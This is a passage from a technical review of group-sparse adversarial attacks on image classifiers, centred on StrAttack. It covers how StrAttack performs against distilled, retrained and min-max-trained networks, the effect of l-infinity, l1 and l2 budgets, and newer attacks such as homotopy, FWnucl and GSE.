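| 8 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

The group enters the sparse copy in round 7, and one round later y and z are equal. The final perturbation therefore has the full norm of 0.3, even though the threshold step subtracts 2 from its input's norm each time. In a real run, the multiplier also pulls z back towards zero, with a strength that grows until it reaches τ. Only groups that help the attack enough to outweigh this pull remain in the perturbation. This is the same comparison as between a gain of 1.5 and a penalty of 2 per unit of length.

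The released code uses ρ = 15 and τ = 3 instead, so its threshold is only 0.2, which would reduce a group with a norm of 1.6 to 1.4 instead of removing it. The lower threshold makes less difference than this example suggests, because ρ mainly affects how quickly the copies come to agree, while the pull on each group still grows to τ. Still, Xu and colleagues report that a larger ρ makes the search converge faster and usually leads to larger perturbations.

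### Overlapping groups and refinement

If groups overlap, one pixel can belong to several of them, so the threshold step can no longer treat each group separately. Xu and colleagues made the exact formula work again by giving every group its own full-size copy of y, but this means that the number of copies grows with the number of groups.

After the main search, a refinement step sets the smallest 3% of the non-zero changes to zero and fixes the set of values that may still change. It then optimises those values again without the group penalty. Xu and colleagues report that this succeeded for 73% of perturbations. When it fails, the released code keeps the unrefined perturbation.

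### Comparison with an attack that has no group structure

Xu and colleagues first attacked undefended networks. They used 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, targeting all nine wrong classes, and 100 ImageNet images with nine random targets each. The table gives averages for randomly chosen targets, with each colour channel counted as a separate value. Every attack in the table succeeded on 100% of images.

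| Dataset | Attack | Values changed | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner l2 | 493 | 21.3 | 1.90 | 0.528 |
| MNIST | StrAttack | 119 | 18.1 | 2.16 | 0.470 |
| MNIST | StrAttack, overlapping groups | 157 | 16.2 | 1.95 | 0.508 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner l2 | 2,956 | 12.1 | 0.347 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10 | StrAttack | 487 | 7.1 | 0.353 | 0.050 |
| CIFAR-10 | StrAttack, overlapping groups | 562 | 7.1 | 0.328 | 0.047 |
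| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner l2 | 263,140 | 198 | 0.679 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet | StrAttack | 52,328 | 152 | 1.06 | 0.075 |

On CIFAR-10, StrAttack changed 487 of the values in an image, or 16%, compared with 96% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The l2 norms of the two perturbations were almost equal. If the 487 changed values filled whole groups, they would take up about 41 of the image's 256 groups.

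Xu and colleagues describe the attack as finding sparse regions "without incurring extra pixel-level perturbations". That is roughly true of the l2 norm on CIFAR-10, but the largest single change there rose from about 9 to 13 of 255 brightness steps. They write that StrAttack had the lowest l-infinity norm on CIFAR-10, which is inconsistent with their own figures. On ImageNet, concentrating the changes raised the l2 norm by 56% and made the largest change 2.5 times as big.

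To check whether the many small changes in a Carlini–Wagner perturbation matter, they also removed the smallest ones until each perturbation changed as few values as StrAttack's. Only 6.7% of the examples still fooled the network, so the small changes are essential to that attack. But the test was one-sided, because the remaining changes were not re-optimised. StrAttack's refinement step re-optimises what remains after removing small changes, and Carlini and Wagner's own l0 attack does the same each time it freezes a pixel.

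Attacks designed for sparsity change far fewer pixels than StrAttack. On MNIST networks of the same design, Zhao and colleagues' l0 attack changed an average of 15.7 pixels, compared with StrAttack's 119. Their l1 attack had an l1 norm of 10.6, compared with StrAttack's 18.1, but its largest change averaged 0.99, so it turned some pixels almost completely from black to white or the reverse. StrAttack is a compromise between these methods and the l2 attack, as it changes a moderate number of pixels by a moderate amount and groups them together.

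The blocks tend to fall on the object. StrAttack changed a few blocks on a goose's head to make the classifier label it a sorrel horse. Xu and colleagues measured this tendency with class activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that count most towards a label. Over 500 ImageNet examples, the part of the perturbation inside the highlighted region had on average 77% of the whole perturbation's l2 norm for StrAttack and 65% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The difference is not large, and the Carlini–Wagner attack also concentrates on the object to some extent.

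Group sparsity did not make the examples less transferable. Xu and colleagues built 1,000 group-sparse examples on Inception v3 and tested them on six other ImageNet networks. The target class was among the network's top five predictions for 25% to 28% of StrAttack examples, compared with 15% to 25% of Carlini–Wagner examples.

### Distilled networks

The paper's main claim about defences is that StrAttack can break "the two defense methods with 100% ASR" (attack success rate). The two methods are defensive distillation and retraining on stored examples. The claim does not cover the min-max network, which the paper tests separately.

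For the distillation test, Xu and colleagues made 9,000 targeted examples on each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, again from 1,000 images with nine targets each. StrAttack succeeded on all of them at every temperature. The released training script covers temperatures from 1 to 100.

Following Carlini and Wagner, they explain that distillation enlarges the logits without changing their relative values, so it cannot stop an attack whose loss depends only on differences between logits.

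The enlarged logits do affect the balance between StrAttack's loss f and its group penalty. If the logits are 20 times as large, so is f, while the penalty stays the same. Attacking a distilled network with c = 0.5 is then like attacking an ordinary one with c = 10. The attack will still reach its target, but the penalty counts for less, so the perturbation may spread over more groups than necessary. An attacker can correct this by dividing c by 20, and the released code searches for a suitable c automatically.

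Xu and colleagues report only the success rate for distilled networks, not the size of the perturbations or the number of groups changed. A group attack can therefore fool a distilled network on every image, but it is unclear whether it needs larger or less concentrated changes to do so. Somewhat larger changes would not be surprising, since Carlini and Wagner needed larger perturbations on distilled CIFAR-10 networks than on undistilled ones.

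Zhao and colleagues had already run their l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with 4,500 examples per attack on each dataset. All four attacks and the Carlini–Wagner l2 attack succeeded 100% of the time at every temperature, so the group structure was not what defeated the defence. Like StrAttack, these attacks use a loss on logit differences.

### Networks retrained on stored examples

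For this test, Xu and colleagues used three MNIST networks. The first had no defence. For the second, they added 9,000 Carlini–Wagner examples with correct labels to the training data, and for the third, 9,000 StrAttack examples. They then built new StrAttack perturbations against each network. All the attacks succeeded, but those on the retrained networks needed larger perturbations.

| Examples added in training | l2, easiest target | l2, random target | l2, hardest target | l1, random target |
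|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.51 | 2.16 | 2.81 | 18.05 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.87 | 2.58 | 3.26 | 25.1 |
| StrAttack | 1.86 | 2.61 | 3.31 | 25.1 |

For random targets, the average l2 norm rose by about a fifth, from 2.16 to about 2.6, and the l1 norm rose by 39%. This is a minimum-distortion test, so these increases measure the defence better than the 100% success rate does. We cannot tell from these figures how many images would have withstood the attack at an l2 limit of, for example, 2.3.

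The l1 norm rose faster than the l2 norm, which suggests that retraining also made the attack spread its changes over more pixels. If a perturbation changes k pixels by equal amounts, its l1 norm is √k times its l2 norm. The average l1 norm divided by the average l2 norm was about 8.4 for the undefended network and 9.7 for each of the retrained ones, corresponding to about 70 and 94 equally changed pixels. These estimates are rough, because real perturbations are uneven and the ratio of two averages generally differs from the average ratio. The paper does not give the number of pixels or groups changed on the retrained networks.

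Training on StrAttack examples gave almost no more protection against StrAttack than training on Carlini–Wagner examples did. The average l2 norms were 2.61 and 2.58 respectively, and the order was reversed for the easiest targets. If the network had learned something specific about concentrated blocks, the difference would probably be larger. It seems more likely that both sets of examples made the network slightly more robust in general.

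Part of the increase may be due to a difference in training time, if the published test used the same settings as the released training script. That script prepares a similar test, with Carlini–Wagner examples and unstructured ADMM examples. It trains the ordinary network for 250 passes over the data and the networks with added examples for only 50. A fair comparison would include a network trained for 50 passes on ordinary images alone.

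Xu and colleagues call this defence adversarial training and cite the paper on ensemble adversarial training by Tramèr and colleagues, but the two procedures have little in common beyond adding adversarial examples to the training data. Ensemble training mainly defends against transferred examples, and Tramèr and colleagues' theoretical guarantee applies only if the attacks are not much stronger on average than the ones in training. In the StrAttack test, the added examples stayed the same throughout training. The attacker then had full access to the finished network, and even ensemble training was not designed to withstand an attack with that access.

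Zhao and colleagues ran the same kind of test with their unstructured l2 attack, using 9,000 stored examples from 1,000 training images. Their attack also had a 100% success rate, with somewhat larger perturbations. The defence's failure, like that of distillation, therefore does not depend on group structure.

Both tests used small networks, with four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers before the output. The CIFAR-10 network in the distillation test classified only 80% of unaltered images correctly before any defence, and the retraining test covered only MNIST. Size alone probably doesn't explain the weak protection from retraining, because the min-max MNIST network did much better with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer before its output.

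### The min-max network

The third test used the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with an l-infinity budget of 0.3. Xu and colleagues made 5,000 untargeted examples with each of three attacks. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the label without changing any pixel by more than 0.3. For StrAttack, they used the refinement step and set γ to zero, so the attack no longer minimised the l2 norm. The table gives success rates in percent.

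| Attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.3 | Budget 0.4 | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative fast gradient sign method | 1 | 2 | 9 | 94 | 654 |
| Carlini–Wagner l-infinity | 1 | 2 | 10 | 96 | 723 |
| StrAttack | 1 | 2 | 10 | 99 | 279 |

At budgets up to 0.3, StrAttack did no better than the Carlini–Wagner attack. Every group-sparse perturbation within an l-infinity budget is also available to an attacker who can change any pixel by up to that budget, so the best group attack cannot beat the best unrestricted one. A network that resists all perturbations within the budget therefore also resists the group-sparse ones. It is more surprising that StrAttack matched the other attacks while changing fewer than half as many pixels.

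The 1% success rate at a budget of 0.1 may come entirely from images that the network misclassified before the attack. An untargeted attack succeeds on such images without changing them. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network misclassifies about 1.2% of unaltered digits, and the released StrAttack code does not exclude these digits from its MNIST tests.

StrAttack's 10% success rate at a budget of 0.3 is close to what much more thorough tests have found. The released code loads a network whose weights were once secret in a public contest, so the results can be compared directly with that contest's leaderboard. *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that the network keeps 92.52% accuracy under a single run of 100-step PGD and 89.62% when PGD has 50 random restarts. The strongest attack on the list, from 2021, leaves 88.00%. StrAttack leaves about 90%, which is within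 about two percentage points of the best attack known for this network, even though it was also designed to keep its changes in a few groups.

The perturbations were not very concentrated, though. They changed an average of 279 pixels, which is 36% of a digit image and covers at least 70 of the 196 groups. On the undefended network, StrAttack changed only 119 pixels, even though that attack was targeted. The min-max network's robustness may explain some of this increase. So may the limit on each pixel's change, because an attacker who cannot change a pixel very much has to change more of them.

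StrAttack succeeded on 99% of images at a budget of 0.4, but this budget exceeds the limit used in training, so the result does not contradict the original claim of robustness. The defence's weakness at this budget is not specific to group attacks, since the other two attacks succeeded on 94% and 96% of images. Sharma and Chen, in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, had also relaxed the contest's limit of 0.3 and used the elastic-net attack to produce transferable adversarial examples for this defence.

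None of the three defence tests limited how many groups could change, although this would be the most natural budget for a group attack. Xu and colleagues also report no results for a min-max network on CIFAR-10. The released code contains a disabled line for loading one.

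## Why the attacker's budget decides the result

When limited to the training budget of 0.3, StrAttack fooled the min-max MNIST network no more often than ordinary attacks did. The best group attack cannot fool any network more often than the best ordinary attack within the same budget. This guarantee does not hold outside the budget, and networks trained against small changes across the whole image often fail against large changes in a few places.

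### Inside the budget, structure is no advantage

Let S be the set of all perturbations that change no pixel by more than ε, and let Sₖ be the members of S that change at most k groups. Everything in Sₖ is also in S, so for any network and any image:

max over δ in Sₖ of L(x + δ, y) ≤ max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y)

Shared perturbations are limited for the same reason. The attacker cannot tailor the perturbation to each image, just as an attacker in a structured group attack cannot change every group.

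For example, a network that resists every change of up to 8/255 per value on 70% of test images also resists every group attack within that limit on the same images, whatever the size, shape or number of the groups. The defender doesn't need to train on group-sparse examples. The same holds for StrAttack, which penalizes changes to many groups but doesn't forbid them, as long as its final perturbation stays within the limit on each value.

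The inequality compares the best possible attacks, as with shared perturbations. If a group attack scores higher than an unstructured one at the same budget, the unstructured attack was not the best one possible.

### A linear example

Min-max training computes the loss only on perturbations within the budget, so it does not directly penalise errors on perturbations outside it.

The example linear classifier takes 16 pixels in four groups of four. The weights are 0.5 in one group and 0.1 in the other three, and the margin on one image is 0.5. An attacker who changes every pixel by the same amount lowers the margin by 4 × 0.5 + 12 × 0.1 = 3.2 per unit of change, and so needs a change of 0.5/3.2 = 0.156 on each pixel. An attacker who changes only the group with the larger weights lowers the margin by 4 × 0.5 = 2 per unit, and so needs a change of 0.25 on each of its four pixels. The table compares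 these two attacks with the attack that has the smallest l2 norm, which changes each pixel in proportion to its weight.

| Attack | Pixels changed | Largest change | l1 | l2 | Sum of group lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal change everywhere | 16 | 0.156 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| Smallest l2 norm | 16 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Heavy group only | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The group attack's l2 norm is only slightly above the minimum, 0.50 against 0.47, although it leaves three quarters of the image alone.

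Suppose the defender claims robustness to changes of up to 0.15 per pixel. The claim is true, because at that limit the dense attack lowers the margin by 0.48 and the group attack by 0.30, both less than the 0.5 needed to fool the classifier. But changing four pixels by 0.25 each still fools it, and a defender who tested only within the l-infinity budget would miss this attack.

A second classifier, with a weight of 0.2 on every pixel and the same margin, is equally robust in l-infinity because its weights also add up to 3.2. Min-max training would give the two classifiers the same loss on this image. But an attacker who may change only one group of four pixels must change each pixel by 0.625 to defeat the second classifier, 2.5 times as much as for the first.

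### The rule for the smallest group attack

The result for the heavy group is a case of a general rule. Let m be the margin of a linear classifier, w_G the weights in group G and δ_G the part of the perturbation in that group. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each group lowers the margin by at most the product of two lengths, so

reduction ≤ Σ ‖w_G‖₂ ‖δ_G‖₂ ≤ (largest ‖w_G‖₂) · Σ ‖δ_G‖₂

where both sums run over all groups. The last factor is the group norm g(δ), the quantity that StrAttack penalises. Changing the label takes a reduction of m, and therefore

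smallest g(δ) = m / (largest ‖w_G‖₂)

The attacker reaches this minimum by putting the whole change into the heaviest group, in proportion to its weights. In the example, the heavy group's weights have a length of √(4 × 0.5²) = 1, so the smallest group norm is 0.5. A light group's weights have a length of 0.2. Attacking it would take a group norm of 2.5, or 1.25 on each pixel, which is more than the whole range from black to white. (The rule itself ignores limits on brightness.)

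For the familiar norms too, the smallest attack is always the margin divided by a measure of the weights, where the measure depends on the attacker's norm, as Croce and Hein (2019) set out in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*.

| What the attacker minimises | Measure of the weights | Its value in the example | Smallest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single change (l-infinity) | Sum of absolute weights | 3.2 | 0.156 |
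| l2 norm | l2 norm | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| l1 norm | Largest absolute weight | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum of group lengths | Length of the heaviest group | 1 | 0.5 |

Training against l-infinity attacks lowers the sum of the weights relative to the margin. That sum can be small even when most of the weight is concentrated in a few places, an arrangement that suits a group attacker.

Many neural networks are piecewise linear. A network built from ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, divides the space of images into regions and is linear inside each. Within a region, the gradient of the difference between two logits takes the place of a linear classifier's weights. Croce and Hein show that the distance formula is exact if the nearest decision boundary is closer than the edge of the region. Otherwise, the distance to the edge is only a lower bound on the size of the smallest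 attack. The same reasoning applies to the group norm.

### How much of a group attack each budget covers

Set inclusion also shows which of the usual training budgets is most relevant to a group attacker. On CIFAR-10, a block of 2 by 2 pixels holds twelve values. For each common budget, the table gives the largest equal change allowed to all twelve values of one block, and the largest group norm at which every perturbation is certain to lie within the budget.

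| Budget | Equal change to one block, in brightness steps | Group norm fully covered |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 8 | 0.03 |
| l2, 0.5 | 36 | 0.5 |
| l1, 12 | 255 | 3.46 |

An l1 budget of 12 covers every change to a single block, including turning it from black to white. StrAttack's average perturbation for random targets on an undefended CIFAR-10 network would fit within the l1 and l2 budgets but not the l-infinity budget, because its largest change is 0.050 and the limit is 0.031. Most tests of adversarial training use networks trained for l-infinity, which is the least favourable of the three budgets for training a network to resist concentrated changes.

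### An l1 attack on the min-max MNIST network

Sharma and Chen tested an attack of this kind in 2017, soon after Mądry and colleagues released their network. They used the elastic-net attack, which Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) introduced in *EAD*. It minimises

c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

where f is Carlini and Wagner's loss on logit differences. After each gradient step, the attack undoes every change no larger than β and shrinks the others by β, so small changes disappear and a few large ones remain.

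Sharma and Chen built adversarial examples from 1,000 MNIST test images to fool three undefended networks at once, then tested them on the min-max network. The table shows the untargeted results, with sizes averaged over successful examples. The confidence κ is the margin by which an example must fool the undefended networks.

| Attack | κ | Success (%) | l1 | l2 | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
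| Elastic-net | 10 | 39.9 | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| Elastic-net | 30 | 94.5 | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| Elastic-net | 50 | 99.6 | 57.7 | 5.8 | 1.00 |
| Carlini–Wagner l2 | 30 | 71.3 | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.76 |
| PGD | – | 99.9 | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |

The largest changes are about three times the 0.3 that the network's training allowed, so the attack does not contradict the original claim. Sharma and Chen object to the limit itself, arguing that l-infinity is a poor measure of visible change because their examples look much cleaner than PGD examples with the same largest change. The comparison with PGD is convincing, since PGD's l1 norm at 0.8 was 14 times as large. But their pictures of untargeted examples use κ = 10, at which only 40% of the attacks worked. At κ = 30 the average l2 norm is 4.2, close to the sizes at which other researchers found that perturbations start to confuse people or alter the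 digit.

Sharma and Chen also tried the obvious remedy, training with a larger l-infinity budget. With a budget of 0.3, the retrained network correctly classified 98.16% of unaltered digits and 91.14% under PGD. At 0.4, both figures fell to 11.35%, the score a network gets by labeling every MNIST test image a 1. To cover a change of 0.8 in twenty pixels, an l-infinity budget must also allow a change of 0.8 in all 784, which no classifier can withstand.

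The choice of norm matters much less for distilled networks. Their training involves no budget, so it doesn't protect against any specific set of perturbations. Chen and colleagues report that elastic-net examples built on an undefended MNIST network fooled a distilled one almost 99% of the time.

### Why one classifier may not be able to resist both

Mądry and colleagues trained for one norm, and that alone might explain Sharma and Chen's result. They could have trained for two, but Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that for some data no classifier can do well against both.

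In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature equals y most of the time and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. One weak feature gives almost no information about the label, but the sum of many is informative.

Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.02. One classifier uses only the strong feature, and another uses only the sum of the weak ones. The table gives their accuracy against the worst perturbation within each budget.

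| Feature used | No attack | l-infinity, 0.04 | l1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

Changing each feature by 0.04 cannot reverse the strong feature, but it can shift the sum of the 10,000 weak features by 400, twice that sum's average size. An l1 budget of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1 but hardly affects the sum of the weak ones.

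The theorem states that no classifier, however complicated, can average more than 50% accuracy over these two attacks when the budgets are 2η and 2. The proof needs only one perturbation of each kind:

1. The l-infinity attacker shifts every weak feature by −2ηy. The weak features now look as if they came from the opposite label, while the strong feature still points to the right one.
2. The l1 attacker reverses the strong feature and leaves the weak ones alone.
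3. After the first attack, an input with label +1 has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. After the second attack, an input with label −1 has exactly the same distribution.
4. The classifier cannot tell these two cases apart, so every answer that is right in one is wrong in the other. The same holds with the labels exchanged. Its accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to exactly 100%, and stronger attacks can only lower them.

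The l1 attacker in this proof changes a single value, so the perturbation is also as group-sparse as possible. The theorem would also hold for an attacker with a limit of 2 on the sum of group lengths.

Tramèr and Boneh note that such data are much simpler than real images and do not prove that the conflict is inevitable in practice. The conflict also requires budgets large enough to reverse each kind of feature. Experiments are needed to determine whether it occurs in photographs.

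### What happened on real images

Tramèr and Boneh trained each network against attacks in one norm and tested it against attacks in several. The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 test images, where an image counts as correct only if every attack in that norm failed. The MNIST budgets were 0.3 in l-infinity, 10 in l1 and 2 in l2. The CIFAR-10 budgets were 4/255 in l-infinity and about 7.8 in l1.

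| Dataset | Trained against | Unaltered | l-infinity | l1 | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Nothing | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 |
| MNIST | l-infinity | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 |
| MNIST | l1 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 |
| MNIST | l2 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Nothing | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | l1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | – |

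On MNIST, l-infinity training gave no protection against l1 attacks. Tramèr and Boneh consider it unfair to call this overfitting, as some researchers had, because the network "achieves exactly what it was trained to do".

The low l1 and l2 figures for that network appeared only when they used gradient-free attacks. Their own gradient-based l1 attack, SLIDE, which changes only the values with the largest gradients at each step, left the network's accuracy at 66.9%, while a gradient-free attack cut it to 15.0%. In l2, accuracy was 78.1% under PGD and 14.0% under a gradient-free attack. So min-max training can mask gradients too, but in norms the network was not trained on.

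The attacker's budget decides the result because some filters in the network's first layer output max(0, α(x − 0.3)) for a pixel of brightness x, with α a positive constant. If an attacker brightens a black pixel by 0.2, the output stays at zero, and if they brighten it by 0.5, the output rises to 0.2α. An attacker with a limit of 0.3 therefore cannot activate these filters from a black pixel. An attacker with a higher limit can, but the filters' slope is zero at a black pixel, so it doesn't show which pixels to change. This affects most pixels in a digit image, since most are black. Tests of such a network with concentrated changes should include an attack that, unlike StrAttack, uses no gradients.

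### Robustness that does carry over

The results on CIFAR-10 are less discouraging than those on MNIST. Training against l1 attacks raised l-infinity accuracy from 0% to 53.4%, although the network had never trained on an l-infinity example. Training against l-infinity attacks raised l1 accuracy less, from 0% to 16.4%.

Training against l-infinity attacks protects better against l2 attacks than against l1 attacks. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, tested a CIFAR-10 network trained only for l-infinity. It correctly classified 83.7% of unaltered images, 48.1% at the l-infinity budget of 8/255, 59.8% at an l2 budget of 0.5 and 7.7% at an l1 budget of 12. They regard l2 as intermediate between l1 and l-infinity, whose perturbations look very different. If an attacker spreads an l2 budget of 0.5 evenly over the image, each value changes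 by only about 2 brightness steps, well below the limit of 8 used in training. Only more concentrated l2 perturbations exceed that limit.

This matters for small group attacks because the l2 budget includes a change of 36 brightness steps to one block. If the 59.8% is accurate, the network is at least that accurate against any such change, even though 36 steps is more than four times its training limit. This protection is a by-product that the training did not guarantee, and it ends somewhere before the l1 budget of 12.

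In their 2019 paper, Croce and Hein found that, for ordinary networks, none of the adversarial examples they found within the l1 budget also lay within the l-infinity budget, or vice versa. But a classifier that resists both kinds of attack also gains robustness in the norms between them, such as l2. If it is linear and withstands perturbations of up to 8/255 in l-infinity and 12 in l1, it must also withstand perturbations of up to 0.61 in l2, which exceeds the usual budget of 0.5. If it is not linear, the guarantee falls to about 0.22.

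Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, compared five types of attack on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They used attacks in the three norms, elastic deformation, which shifts pixels around, and an attack that alters an image's JPEG encoding. Networks trained for l2 did slightly worse against l-infinity attacks than networks trained for l-infinity, but better against every other type of attack. Training on strong elastic deformations lowered accuracy against every other type. Kang and colleagues also showed that a poorly chosen range of budgets can make one attack look weaker than another, so they varied each budget widely. The CIFAR-10 tests above used a single budget per norm, which makes their comparisons less reliable.

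### Does an l1 attack need large changes?

An attacker's success within an l1 budget could come from concentrated or spread-out changes, since the budget allows both. To distinguish the two, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat capped the change to each value while keeping the l1 budget fixed, in *How Much Do ℓ_1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026). They tried caps from 64/255 down to 2/255 and recorded the tightest one at which an attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate.

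The attacker has to respect the cap during the search. Suppose a gradient step proposes changes of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 to three values, with an l1 budget of 0.5 and a cap of 0.25 on each change. The nearest perturbation that obeys both limits is 0.25, 0.225 and 0.025, which uses the whole budget. If the attacker applies only the l1 limit, the result is 0.5, 0 and 0, and clipping it afterwards leaves 0.25, 0 and 0, which uses only half the budget. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, one attack succeeded on 92.2% of images when it searched within the cap and on 46.7% when Shirian and colleagues clipped its results afterwards. A second attack succeeded on 91.9% when it searched within the cap and on 3.8% with clipping afterwards.

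On ordinary networks, the attacks hardly needed large changes. Shirian and colleagues tested each of six networks with three attacks: SLIDE, an l1 version of AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD (APGD), and FMN, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation. The l1 budget was 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 for ImageNet. In all 18 cases, the attack kept at least 95% of its success rate with the largest change capped at 32/255 or less. The median share kept was 97%, while the median size of the largest change fell by 80%. Because the caps were chosen to keep at least 95%, the median cap is more informative than the 97%. It was 8/255, the usual l-infinity budget on CIFAR-10. Requiring 99% of the original success raises the median cap to 32/255.

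Some capped attacks beat the uncapped ones. On one ImageNet network, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the best uncapped attack must succeed on at least 78.75% of images, and APGD's uncapped result was at least 15 percentage points below that best attack. On another network, a capped attack's lead shrank from 4 points to 2 when Shirian and colleagues ran each version five times.

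A cap on how much each value can change does not control where the changes occur. With an l1 budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255, an attacker who spends the whole budget must change at least 64 values, which could all fit in six of the 256 blocks in a CIFAR-10 image. An attack can therefore spread its changes over more values and still be group-sparse.

Adversarially trained networks varied much more. The table gives the tightest cap that kept 95% of the success rate and the exact share kept.

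| Dataset | Trained against | Attack | Tightest cap (brightness steps) | Success kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l1 | APGD | 32 | 96.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | l1 | SLIDE | 64 | 98.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | l1, l2 and l-infinity | APGD | 64 | 98.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | l1, l2 and l-infinity | SLIDE | 64 | 99.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | APGD | None worked | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | SLIDE | 64 | 97.46 |
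| ImageNet | l-infinity | APGD | None worked | 100 |
| ImageNet | l-infinity | SLIDE | 4 | 100 |

The SLIDE rows are harder to interpret because Shirian and colleagues enforced the l1 limit differently in the capped and uncapped runs. This difference may partly explain the surprising result for SLIDE on ImageNet.

The APGD rows are a cleaner test, and they are consistent with the geometry. With no cap on the change to each value, APGD succeeded on 28.5% of the images that the l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network had classified correctly. With a cap of 64/255, eight times the usual training budget, it kept less than 95% of that success. An ordinary network fails against small changes as well as large ones, so a cap hinders the attacker little. L-infinity training removes many of the small-change attacks, so more of the attacker's remaining success depends on large changes to a few values.

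## Newer group attacks on adversarially trained models, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, researchers have found better ways than StrAttack's to choose which pixels a group attack changes. On undefended networks, the newer attacks change fewer pixels and keep them closer together. Their results on adversarially trained networks are harder to interpret. In one comparison, StrAttack and the newer attack GSE fooled a robust ImageNet network on nearly every image, but their perturbations were more than four times as large as the network's training had allowed for. A 2026 attack uses wave patterns instead of pixel blocks. Its examples transfer well between robust networks, but its budget doesn't limit how much any single pixel can change.

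### Switches, falling penalties and low-rank patterns

StrAttack penalises the length of the change in each block, so the attacker controls the number of changed pixels only indirectly. Perturbation factorization, which Fan and co-authors introduced in 2020, writes each change as a product:

δᵢ = sᵢ · rᵢ

Here sᵢ is a switch, either 0 or 1, and rᵢ is the size of the change. The attack limits how many values may change by capping the sum of the switches. Gradient methods can't handle switches directly, so the attack treats them as continuous numbers and gradually forces them to 0 or 1. It does this with a variant of ADMM, which StrAttack also uses.

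The homotopy attack of 2021 starts with a sparsity penalty so heavy that the best perturbation is zero. It then lowers the penalty in stages, starting each stage from the sparse result of the one before. A cap on the number of newly changed values per stage prevents a small drop in the penalty from adding thousands of changes at once. The attack's group version either keeps a group's whole change or sets it to zero. Suppose a gradient step would change each of the 12 values in a group by 0.04, which gives a squared length of 0.0192. If the current threshold is 0.03, the group stays unchanged. Once the threshold falls to 0.015, each value changes by the full 0.04, whereas StrAttack's threshold step would have shrunk the change.

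*Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* reports that the group version of its homotopy attack always reached its target on undefended networks without changing any value by more than 0.05. It changed an average of 5.5 out of 80 groups on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 out of 423 on ImageNet. In the paper's CIFAR-10 test of sparsity without groups, the homotopy attack changed an average of 165 values, compared with 518 for perturbation factorization and 546 for StrAttack.

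*Minimally Distorted Structured Adversarial Attacks* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2022) uses a different kind of structure in its attack, FWnucl. The attack treats the change to a group of pixels as a matrix and limits its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This favours matrices of low rank, whose rows are combinations of a few basic rows. For example, if a 2 by 2 block changes by 0.04 and 0.02 in the top row and by 0.02 and 0.01 in the bottom row, the second row is half the first, so the matrix has rank one. Its only non-zero singular value is 0.05, which is also the l2 length of the change.

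FWnucl builds its perturbation with the Frank–Wolfe method. At each step, the attack finds the single group and rank-one pattern that would do the most damage within the limit, then moves part of the way towards it, so after ten steps the perturbation covers at most ten groups. The attacker can take the groups from a segmentation of the image and give each its own limit, for instance to allow larger changes in busy areas where people notice them less. The result looks like a local blur. Kazemi and colleagues required the change to be unsuspicious, but not necessarily invisible.

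These three attacks compute each perturbation by optimisation. *Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack Via Exact Group Sparsity Training* (2024) instead trains a generative model to produce group-sparse perturbations that transfer to other networks.

### How GSE grows its groups

*GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2023) presents an attack that picks a few pixels and expands the changed region outwards from them, instead of using predefined groups. The first phase chooses the pixels, and the second chooses the size of the changes.

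In the first phase, each value wᵢ of the perturbation has a penalty of λᵢ√|wᵢ|. The square root rises steeply near zero, so the penalty eliminates small changes but barely affects large ones. After each gradient step, the attack sets a value to zero if its size is below

1.5 · λᵢ^(2/3)

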